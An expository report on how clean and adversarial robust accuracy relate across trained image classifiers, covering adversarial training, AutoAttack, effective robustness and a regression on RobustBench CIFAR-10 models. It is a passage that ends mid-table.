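# Clean accuracy and adversarial robust accuracy: why they tend to rise together across trained models, and where the pattern breaks

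## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and how one limits the other

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The usual measure of its performance is clean accuracy, C, the share of test images not used in its training that it labels correctly. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would notice little or no difference. Robust accuracy, R, is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit.

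A network can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy for an ordinarily trained network of a common design. For every image the network had labelled correctly, the attack found a small change that made the network label it incorrectly.

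A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, shows how this can happen. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, points out that an attacker can push every pixel value in whichever direction hurts the classifier, so that many tiny effects add up. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, each with a weight of size 0.01, and the attacker may move each value by 0.03. The attacker can then shift the sum by about 0.92. Random noise of the same size would shift it by only about 0.017, because the changes would mostly cancel out.

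### Threat models and budgets

A robust accuracy figure is meaningful only for a stated threat model, which is the set of alterations the attacker may make. The most common threat models cap the size of the alteration in some norm (a way of measuring the length of a list of numbers). This cap is called the perturbation budget, or epsilon.

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on the original scale. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, an l2 budget of 0.5 allows only about 2.3 steps per value, but the attacker may instead use it all to change a single value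 by half the full range.

Most of the research uses two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, 10,000 of them for testing, in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and a typical network takes them at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses perturbation limits of l-infinity 8/255 and l2 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and l-infinity 4/255 on ImageNet.

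These budgets are meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same. Some limit is needed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can move each pixel by more than half the range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. The attacker in these tests knows the whole model, including its weights. The threat model excludes rotations, colour shifts and most other possible changes to a picture, and Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient.

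### Adversarial training

The standard way to raise R is adversarial training, which means training on images that an attack has already altered. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its true label and δ for the alteration. The loss L grows as the network's output moves away from the true label, and the expectation averages over images. Ordinary training minimises the same average without the inner maximum.

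In each training step of their CIFAR-10 experiments, the program drew a batch of training images and added a random change to each, within the budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. It then computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to find whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss. It moved every value by 2 in the direction that increased the loss, and put any value that had left the permitted range back at the edge. For example, a value of 120 could range from 112 to 128. From a random start at 123, it might climb to 125 and then 127, and the next move, to 129, would end at 128. After seven such moves, the program computed the gradient of the loss on the altered images, with their original labels, and adjusted the weights to lower that loss.

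The search over pixels is called projected gradient descent, or PGD, although here it increases the loss. It slows training because each update of the weights needs seven extra gradient computations. A theorem by Danskin justifies training on the altered images. It shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst alteration gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and seven steps find the worst alteration only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall consistently during training.

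The wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained version had 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

### AutoAttack, and why a robust accuracy is an upper estimate

Those three attacks targeted the same weights and differed only in the attacker's effort. Computing R exactly would require checking every permitted alteration of every image, which is computationally intractable in general. When an attack fails on an image, either no harmful alteration exists or the search missed it, and both cases are counted as robust. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of R, and we can trust it only to the extent that stronger attacks fail to lower it.

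AutoAttack is the common test of robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody has to tune them to a particular model. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One increases the usual training loss, and the other increases a loss based on the relative gaps between the classifier's scores, which still works when a model is so confident that the gradient of the usual loss is zero. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

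A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group had 87.14% clean accuracy. It classified between 44.28% and 53.10% of the images correctly under each of the four attacks alone, and 44.04% under all four together. The combined figure is lower because the attacks succeed on partly different images. The model's published robust accuracy was 47.04%. Croce and Hein tested 49 models, and for all but one they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

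Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test rather than the ultimate attack, and at least one case supports this. Croce and colleagues describe a defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack cut it to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one cut it to 7.40%. Certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no permitted alteration changes a given prediction, instead give lower bounds on robust accuracy, often far below what attacks suggest. Occasionally the two are close. For one handwritten-digit classifier, Croce and Hein list a proven lower bound of 93.32% and an AutoAttack result of 93.96%, so the true value lies in between.

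### The identity R = C × S

Part of the link between clean and robust accuracy follows from their definitions. Every attack budget allows the attacker to leave an image unchanged, so an image that the classifier gets wrong when clean also counts as a robust error. Robust accuracy R therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy C.

Let N be the number of test images, N<sub>C</sub> the number correct when clean and N<sub>R</sub> the number still correct under attack. Then

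$$R = \frac{N_R}{N} = \frac{N_C}{N}\times\frac{N_R}{N_C} = C \times S$$

where S, the stability, is the share of correctly classified clean images that survive the attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, state the same equation with S written as one minus the attack success rate, and they count successes only on images that were correct to begin with. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) builds the condition into its definition of robust accuracy: the image must be correct when clean, and its label must hold throughout the budget.

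The two factors should be considered separately because R combines them. For this reason, *RobustBlack* (2024), a comparison of attacks on different defences, uses attack success rates instead of robust accuracies. High stability alone does not make a classifier good. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), which defines stability over all inputs and not just the correctly classified ones, gives the example of a classifier that always returns the same label, so that no attack can change its answer. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, such a classifier has S = 100% and C = R = 10%. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse to a single label in this way under adversarial training. By contrast, the ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy has S = 0.

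The same count works for errors. An image can fail the robust test because the classifier was wrong from the start, or because it was right and the attacker could flip it:

$$1 - R = (1 - C) + C\,(1 - S)$$

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) call the two terms natural error and boundary error. The second name refers to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, because flippable images lie within the attacker's reach of it. Their training method, TRADES, balances the two terms with an adjustable weight.

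In an invented test of 1,000 images, the classifier labels 900 correctly, and 600 of those stay correct under attack. So C is 90%, S is 600/900 or 66.7%, and R is 60%. The robust error of 40% consists of 10 points of clean error and 30 points from correctly labeled images that the attack flips. The table changes C and S one at a time, then together.

| Case | C | S | R | Clean error | Correct but flippable |
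|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 10% | 30.0% |
| Only C changes | 95% | 66.7% | 63.3% | 5% | 31.7% |
| Only S changes | 90% | 75.0% | 67.5% | 10% | 22.5% |
| C falls, S rises | 85% | 80.0% | 68.0% | 15% | 17.0% |

If S stays fixed, raising clean accuracy by five points raises robust accuracy by 3.3 points. Among models with equal stability, R would therefore rise with C by arithmetic alone. But the identity allows S to change. If the attacker can flip all 50 newly correct images, R stays at 60% and S drops to 63.2%. The last row shows a trade-off, with R rising by eight points while C falls by five. At that lower C, R exceeds 60% only if S is above 60/85, or 70.6%.

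The robust accuracy of published models can be split in the same way. The model from Mądry's group has an S of 50.5% (44.04 divided by 87.14). Another CIFAR-10 model in the tests by Croce and Hein, by Carmon and colleagues, has 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy, so its S is 66.4%. It leads on both scores, but its higher C accounts for very little of its 15.5-point lead in R. Raising the Mądry-group model's C to 89.69% while keeping its S the same would add only about 1.3 points to its R.

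Evaluators report both C and R because models with the same R can differ in C. A model with 60% robust accuracy could be right on 90% of clean images or only 70%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, notes that where attacks are unlikely and would do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

### Two comparisons

"Do clean and robust accuracy rise together?" can mean two different things, and the answers differ.

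One can compare many separately built models to see whether those with higher C also have higher R. Such models differ in training data, network size, length of training and much else, and some of these differences may help both scores. Croce and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10, improvements in robust accuracy often come with improvements in clean accuracy. A line fitted to such a collection also predicts each model's R from its C, and a model's effective robustness is the amount by which its R exceeds that prediction.

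One can also retrain a single model with one setting changed, such as the attack budget, keep the data and architecture the same, and compare the results. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. When they trained on the full dataset, clean accuracy declined as the training attack grew stronger, but with very few training images, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy.

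Both patterns can hold in the same set of models. Suppose one laboratory trains a small network at two budgets and gets 85% clean accuracy with 50% robust accuracy, then 82% with 53%. Another laboratory, with a larger network and more data, gets 92% with 62%, then 89% with 65%. Within each laboratory, clean accuracy falls by three points as robust accuracy rises by three. Across all four models, a line fitted to the results slopes upward because the second laboratory's models have higher clean and robust accuracy than the first's. Someone choosing among finished models can use that line, but it is no reason to expect that raising a particular model's clean accuracy will make it more robust.

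The upward pattern also depends on which models are included, because it concerns adversarially trained ones. The ordinarily trained network from Salvatore and colleagues has higher clean accuracy than any of the four invented models, but it has no robust accuracy.

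## Effective robustness and the 204-model ImageNet study

Researchers first measured effective robustness on new photographs rather than attacked ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 trained ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, about a billion predictions in all. It studied distribution shift, where the test images come from a different source than the training images. The paper calls a shift natural if the test photographs are unmodified, and synthetic if the images have been altered with noise, blur or an adversarial attack. Its natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a new test set made by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

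### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. Model a scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the harder one, and model b scores 90% and 76%. Model b is one point better on the harder test, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the tests, while model a's drops only 5. They want to call model a more robust, because model b's score on the harder test comes from being a better classifier overall.

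To separate the two, they define a baseline β(x), the accuracy on the harder test that one would expect from an ordinary model with accuracy x on the original test. The effective robustness of a model f is what remains after subtracting it:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc<sub>1</sub> is accuracy on the original test and acc<sub>2</sub> is accuracy on the harder one. Ordinary models also lose accuracy on the harder test, so the drops of 5 and 14 points are not themselves effective robustness. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the original test score 65% on the harder one, and those that score 90% score 78% (invented figures). Then ρ is +10 points for model a and −2 points for model b.

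Relative robustness compares a model f′, made with some method meant to improve robustness, with the same model f made without it:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

If someone had produced model b by changing the training of model a, τ would be +1 point even though ρ had fallen by 12. A method can also raise ρ while lowering both accuracies, in which case there is no reason to use it. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for both quantities to be positive. Effective robustness compares a model with the trend across many separately built models, while relative robustness compares it with its own earlier version. Using both measures separates these comparisons, which people often mix when they say the accuracies are "rising together".

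### Fitting the line, and the choice of axes

The baseline is a line fitted to 78 standard models, which were trained only on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet training set and were not designed for robustness. The study also included 86 models with a robustness method and 30 trained on much more data (these counts add up to 194, and the paper does not explain the other ten). The fit excludes these two groups. If it included them, a method that worked would raise the line, and its effect would look smaller than it was.

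Taori and colleagues did not fit the line to the raw percentages. They first applied the logit, ln(x/(1−x)), to both accuracies. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the resulting baseline as

$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

where w and b are the fitted slope and intercept, and expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. The logit stretches the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, while going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, adds 0.75. On these axes the 78 models lay almost exactly on a line for ImageNetV2, with an r² of 1.00 (r² is the share of the variation in one score that the line accounts for). The r² was 0.95 for ObjectNet and fell to 0.83 for one set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

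The choice of axes can change whether a model falls above or below the trend. Suppose we fit the trend to two models, one with 70% accuracy on the original test and 40% on the harder one, the other with 90% and 60%. A straight line on ordinary axes and a straight line on logit axes both pass through these points, but they predict different accuracies on the harder test everywhere else.

| Accuracy on the original test | Prediction, ordinary axes | Prediction, logit axes |
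|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| 70% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 80% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 90% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 95% | 65.0% | 70.1% |

A model with accuracies of 80% and 49% is one point below the line fitted on ordinary axes and one point above the line fitted on logit axes. A model with 95% and 68% has an effective robustness of +3.0 on ordinary axes and −2.1 on logit axes. The two values differ most outside the range of the fitted models, where a record-setting model is likely to be. Taori and colleagues chose the logit because it gave the tightest fits. This rule is reasonable, but it gives less guidance when the fitted models span a narrow range and both lines fit about equally well.

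### What the 204 models showed

Changing the architecture moved models along the line but hardly ever off it. AlexNet, the oldest design in the collection, had 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet and an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, had 76.1% accuracy and an effective robustness of −0.77 points. EfficientNet-B5 had 83.1% and +0.17 points. From AlexNet to EfficientNet-B5, accuracy rose by almost 27 points, while effective robustness rose by less than half a point.

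Extra training data was the main exception, though it didn't help consistently. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5, but one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23. The most accurate model, EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), scored 88.3% on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 7.5 points lower on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6-point drop predicted by the line. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on less data, down to 1/32 of ImageNet. These models were less accurate on both tests but stayed on the line.

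Adversarially trained models did best on video. ImageNet-Vid-Robust tests a model on a video frame and up to 20 similar neighbouring frames, and counts it as wrong if it misclassifies any of them. Like robust accuracy, the score is a worst case over small changes, but these changes occur naturally between frames. Models built to resist norm-bounded attacks had an average ρ of 6.7 points, measured against a line that predicts the worst-frame score from accuracy on single frames. The ResNet-50 versions alone had an average ρ of 4.3 points and an average τ of −8.5. They lost fewer of their correct answers between neighbouring frames, but they classified fewer single frames correctly, so an ordinary ResNet-50 still had higher worst-frame accuracy. On a second video set, YTBB-Robust, the average ρ was 4.9 points and the average τ, again for the ResNet-50 versions, was −0.7.

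There are exceptions in the other direction. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained network with an added denoising step had a ρ of 22.7 points and a τ of 5.7. In general, though, resistance to attacks predicted performance on new photographs poorly. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between accuracy under attack and effective robustness was −0.05 on ImageNetV2, compared with 0.84 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, where the changes are small and local, as in an attack.

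### When natural shifts produce a line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how general these lines are, with more than 3,000 trained models and many kinds of shift. For models trained on CIFAR-10, r² was 0.997 on a newly collected version of the test set and 0.991 on a test set with the same ten classes drawn from ImageNet. For satellite photographs, r² was 0.984 when the test images came from later years. Neural networks fell on the same line as much older methods such as nearest neighbours. Changing the network's size, the length of training or the number of training images moved a model along the line without changing the fit.

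Under other shifts, the models' accuracies did not fall along a line. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% accuracy on the original test scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. When random pixel noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an r² of only 0.44.

A simple mathematical model accounts for some of this. Take two classes that form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, with centres μ and −μ and spread σ, and a linear classifier with weights θ. The shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, and it also moves the centres some distance in a random direction. Miller and colleagues proved that

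$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)$$

with an error that shrinks like 1/√d. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup>, called the probit, is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function and stretches the axes much as the logit does. The random move barely matters because, in many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ that was chosen without knowledge of it. All linear classifiers therefore lie near one line, whatever their accuracy.

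The proof holds only if the clouds keep their shape, and pixel noise changes the shape of real image data. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, so its pixel values vary together in the same way. The r² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the change in shape is one cause of the weaker correlation, though the theory does not explain why the relationship on CIFAR-10 is close to linear under fog (r² of 0.990) but not under ordinary noise.

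The slope can also be negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can make accuracy on the shifted test fall as accuracy on the original test rises. A model's residual from the line means little if the baseline models scatter widely around it, so *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) checks for a strong linear relation among the baseline models each time before computing effective robustness.

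### An attack as the harder test

All models classify the same photographs on ImageNetV2, but in an adversarial attack each model gets images altered specifically to fool it. This violates the proof's assumption that the shift is chosen without knowledge of the classifier. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can become highly non-linear when someone who knows the models chooses the shift.

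Even a mild version of such targeting can keep a single line from fitting the results. ImageNet-A, another test set in the 204-model study, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A, so Taori and colleagues fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy.

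The Gaussian setting also shows what an attack on each individual image does. Let the attacker move every point by up to ε in the worst direction for a given linear classifier. For an l2 budget the algebra gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(R) = \Phi^{-1}(C) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}$$

which is again a perfect line, the same for every classifier. For an l-infinity budget it gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(R) = \Phi^{-1}(C) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{\|\theta\|_1}{\|\theta\|_2}$$

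where the numerator is the sum of the absolute weights and the denominator their Euclidean length. This ratio is 1 if the classifier uses a single pixel value and √d if it weights all of them equally, so for a CIFAR-10 image it can be anywhere between 1 and 55. Two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can then differ enormously in robust accuracy. Neural networks have no such formula, but they have the same freedom: clean accuracy does not fix how sensitive a network is to a worst-case change, and the training method strongly affects it. A line through robust accuracies therefore needs the fitted models to have something else in common, such as similar adversarial training.

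They also need it for a more practical reason. At the usual budgets, ordinary models have robust accuracies at or near zero. The logit of zero is minus infinity, so such models cannot appear on a logit plot. Taori and colleagues could include standard models in their attack tests because their attacks were weak, with l-infinity budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and l2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.5. Among the standard models, average accuracy under these four attacks still shows little relation to clean accuracy.

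| Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under four weak attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 21.2% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.1% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.4% | about 60% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained at 8/255 | 47.9% | 47.0% |

So the line has to be fitted to adversarially trained models, which changes what a residual means. On ImageNetV2, a model with zero effective robustness was no better than one trained without regard to robustness. Under attack, such a model is as robust as other adversarially trained models with the same clean accuracy, which may be very robust compared with an ordinary network. Relative robustness also needs a new reference. If the ordinary version of a network has R = 0, then τ equals the new model's R and is positive for every defence that works at all. Comparing the model with another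 adversarially trained version is more informative.

The cap on R limits residuals from above. Since R cannot exceed C, effective robustness cannot exceed C − β(C). Writing R as C × S gives

$$\rho = C\left(S - \frac{\beta(C)}{C}\right)$$

so the residual is the model's stability minus the stability that the line implies at that clean accuracy, scaled by C. The last row of the table shows a model almost at the cap. It has 47.9% clean accuracy and keeps 47.0% under the weak attacks, so more stability could add at most 0.9 points. Neither ordinary nor logit axes build this limit into the line, and a fitted line can predict an R above C if someone extends it far enough.

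Residuals also depend on the attack budget. At a budget of zero, R equals C for every model, so every residual is zero. The ranking of the models can change as the budget grows from there to the point where every model fails. Under the weak attacks, the ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 beats the one trained at 8/255 by about 13 points, almost entirely because its clean accuracy is higher. Both have a stability above 95%. Under a stronger attack, the 8/255 model would match the 4/255 model if its stability were 1.3 times as high. Effective robustness at an attack budget of 8/255 therefore can't be inferred from the value at 4/255 and has to be measured separately.

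The choice of baseline group can matter more than any of this. In the example of the two invented laboratories, the first has one model with 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy and another with 82% and 53%. The second laboratory's models have 92% and 62%, and 89% and 65%. On ordinary axes, a line through all four has a slope of about 1.3, and the model with 92% and 62% lies 2 points below it. That baseline includes the other model from the same laboratory. A line through only the first laboratory's models, which are smaller and trained on less data, slopes downward and predicts 43% robust accuracy at 92% clean accuracy, so the same model lies 19 points above it. Any claim that a network design is more robust to attack than its clean accuracy predicts depends on the choice of baseline, as do the figures in OODRobustBench, a benchmark that extends effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

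### Training data as a hidden difference

Shi and colleagues found the same problem with natural shifts. They compared ordinary ImageNet models with CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions and were trained here on a captioned collection called YFCC. With ImageNet as the original test and ImageNetV2 as the harder one, the CLIP models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' line. When the original test was instead drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the CLIP models' line. Each group seemed more robust when the original test did not match its training data, because the mismatch lowered its score on that test and therefore the score predicted for it on the harder test.

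Their remedy is to predict accuracy on the harder test from two original tests at once, one for each source of training data. The line becomes a plane:

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

A line based on ImageNet accuracy alone predicted ImageNet-R accuracy poorly (r² = 0.216) for 107 models trained on ImageNet, on LAION, another captioned collection, or on mixtures of the two. Using the plane instead raised r² to 0.982 and reduced the LAION models' effective robustness, averaged over four harder tests, from 5.96 points to zero.

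Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models have no extra robustness once one accounts for their training data. The LAION models still classify renditions just as well, so someone choosing a classifier for paintings should still prefer them to ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. The plane fit shows that their training data can account for this advantage, which matters to someone deciding whether to copy the training method. A considerable gap can remain, though. For two downloaded LAION models not used in the fit, effective robustness on ImageNet-R fell from 39.8 points to 7.5.

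The method requires knowing what every model was trained on. Shi and colleagues studied only natural shifts, but the warning also applies to attacks. Some adversarially trained models used only the CIFAR-10 training set, while others used many additional images, so two models with equal clean accuracy may have reached it with different data. If we fit a line using clean accuracy alone, we can mistakenly attribute a gain to a network's design when it came from the training data.

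### Residuals and ratios

Some researchers divide accuracy on the harder test by accuracy on the original one instead of fitting a line. Under attack this ratio is R/C, the stability S. It requires no baseline group, but it measures something different. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of vision transformers (a type of image network), computed both measures for networks trained to imitate another network. Effective robustness measured by the ratio had a correlation of 0.978 with the length of training. When it was measured by residuals from a fitted line, the correlation was between −0.56 and −0.85, depending on the baseline group. Later versions of the networks gained accuracy on the harder tests, but less than the trend across models predicted from their gains on the original test. The baseline had only 24 models, with original-test accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%,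 and the paper treats the residuals as a check on its main measure, not a replacement for it.

The same reversal is easy to produce with C and R. The earlier line on ordinary axes predicts 50% robust accuracy at 80% clean accuracy and 60% at 90%. A model with C = 80% and R = 49% has a stability of 61.3% and lies one point below the line. A model with C = 90% and R = 58% has a higher stability, 64.4%, but lies two points below the line, because stability along the line rises from 62.5% to 66.7% between those clean accuracies.

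## How strong the relation is on public collections of robust models

Clean and robust accuracy rise together closely in some large collections of adversarially trained models, but are nearly unrelated in others. Most of the difference comes from which models each collection contains.

### The leaderboard and its rules for admission

RobustBench is the most widely used of these collections. On 2 April 2026, its table for CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks of 8/255 listed 98 defended models and one ordinarily trained network for comparison. The newest model dated from 2024. For each model, the table gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy any attack has produced so far.

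Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that standard attacks can test fairly, and they set three conditions. First, the classifier's output must generally have a non-zero gradient with respect to the pixels. A network that begins by rounding pixel values to a few levels fails this condition because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack makes no progress even when harmful alterations exist. Second, the classifier must be deterministic, since random steps make gradients noisy and can change the answer for the same image from one run to the next. Third, it must not run an optimisation loop before answering, such as a search for a cleaned-up version of the image, because an attacker would have to compute gradients through the whole loop.

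A new entry needs a public paper, and its developers must share the trained weights with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack on the model. The maintainers can temporarily list a model without weights, marked as unverified. They also flag a result as potentially unreliable if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result. That usually means the gradients were a poor guide for the other attacks.

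The table has no minimum accuracy requirement, so it includes defences that failed completely. It also includes models built for other goals, such as small size or training with little compute. Croce and colleagues plotted 54 of the CIFAR-10 models but did not fit a line. They concluded that extra training data reduces the trade-off, but that every model with high robust accuracy still had noticeably lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks.

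Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large. They trained a simple detector on the frequency patterns of a network's internal activations, and it missed only 0.33% of the CIFAR-10 images altered by AutoAttack. AutoAttack also became easier to detect at higher resolutions. The attacks were not designed to evade the detector, so these detection rates are probably optimistic. The objection doesn't affect whether C and R move together at 8/255, but it is one reason not to apply a line fitted on CIFAR-10 to larger images.

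### A regression on one architecture

The following regression is this report's own calculation from the April 2026 table. It uses only WideResNet-28-10 models, which have 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels per layer, so that differences between architectures cannot produce the relation. It leaves out one entry that changed the activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) and includes the other 21. R is the best known robust accuracy, which for these models is at most 0.06 points below the AutoAttack figure.

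The last column gives each model's distance from a line fitted to the first 16 entries, which all have robust accuracies above 50%. The labels are shortened titles of the entries' papers.

| Entry | Additional training images | C | R | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled KL loss | 20 million synthetic | 92.16 | 67.73 | +3.0 |
| Better diffusion models | 20 million synthetic | 92.44 | 67.31 | +2.2 |
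| Decision boundary dynamics | 10 million synthetic | 93.69 | 63.89 | −2.9 |
| Generated data | 100 million synthetic | 87.50 | 63.38 | +4.9 |
| Limits of adversarial training | photographs | 89.48 | 62.76 | +1.6 |
| Reconcilable by definition | 1 million synthetic | 88.61 | 61.04 | +1.1 |
| Helper-based training | 1 million synthetic | 88.16 | 60.97 | +1.6 |
| Fixing data augmentation | 1 million synthetic | 87.33 | 60.73 | +2.5 |
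| Adversarial weight perturbation | photographs | 88.25 | 60.04 | +0.5 |
| Persistency of excitation | photographs | 89.46 | 59.66 | −1.5 |
| Geometry-aware reweighting | photographs | 89.36 | 59.64 | −1.4 |
| Unlabeled data | photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 | −1.9 |
| HYDRA (a pruned network) | photographs | 88.98 | 57.14 | −3.3 |
| Misclassified examples | photographs | 87.50 | 56.29 | −2.2 |
| Are labels required? | photographs | 86.46 | 56.03 | −1.1 |
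| Pre-training | photographs | 87.11 | 54.92 | −3.1 |
| Feature Scattering | none | 89.98 | 36.64 | −25.2 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | none | 90.25 | 36.45 | −25.7 |
| Bilateral | none | 92.80 | 29.35 | −36.2 |
| ClusTR | none | 91.03 | 0.00 | −63.2 |
| Standardly trained model | none | 94.78 | 0.00 | −68.3 |

For the first 16 entries, the mean of C is 89.14 and the mean of R is 60.69. The squared deviations from these means add up to 63.3 for C and 206.3 for R, and the products of the paired deviations add up to 84.8. The slope is therefore 84.8/63.3, or 1.34, and the correlation is

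$$r = \frac{84.8}{\sqrt{63.3 \times 206.3}} = 0.74$$

The fitted line is R = 1.34 × C − 58.7, where R is robust accuracy and C is clean accuracy, both in percent. On average, a model with one more point of clean accuracy has about 1.3 more points of robust accuracy.

With all 21 entries, the three sums become 105.9, 7,797 and −408.8. The slope is then −3.86 and the correlation −0.45.

Even the positive result is moderate. An r of 0.74 means that clean accuracy accounts for 55% of the variation in R, and the models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two of them have the same clean accuracy, 87.50%, but their robust accuracies differ by 7.1 points. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from 0.39 to 0.90 if the 16 models were independent, but many used the same additional images, so the real uncertainty is larger.

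Some of the slope follows from the identity R = C × S. Stability averages about 68% in this group. If every model had that stability, R would rise by 0.68 points for each point of C. The fitted slope is twice as steep because stability also rises along the line, from 66.5% at a clean accuracy of 87% to 70.8% at 93%. But the slope's 95% interval, 0.65 to 2.03, just includes 0.68, so these 16 models are weak evidence that more accurate models are also more stable.

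Much of the correlation comes from the three models with clean accuracies above 92%, all trained with 10 or 20 million synthetic images. Without them, r falls to 0.39. The distances from the line also depend on the training data. Six of the seven models trained with synthetic images lie above the line, and seven of the nine trained with additional photographs lie below it. The models trained with synthetic images are mostly newer, so better training methods could explain part of this difference.

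### What the 50% cut-off does

Choosing models by their robust accuracy and then studying robust accuracy is selection on the outcome, which can greatly change a fitted line.

| WideResNet-28-10 entries in the fit | Models | Correlation | Slope |
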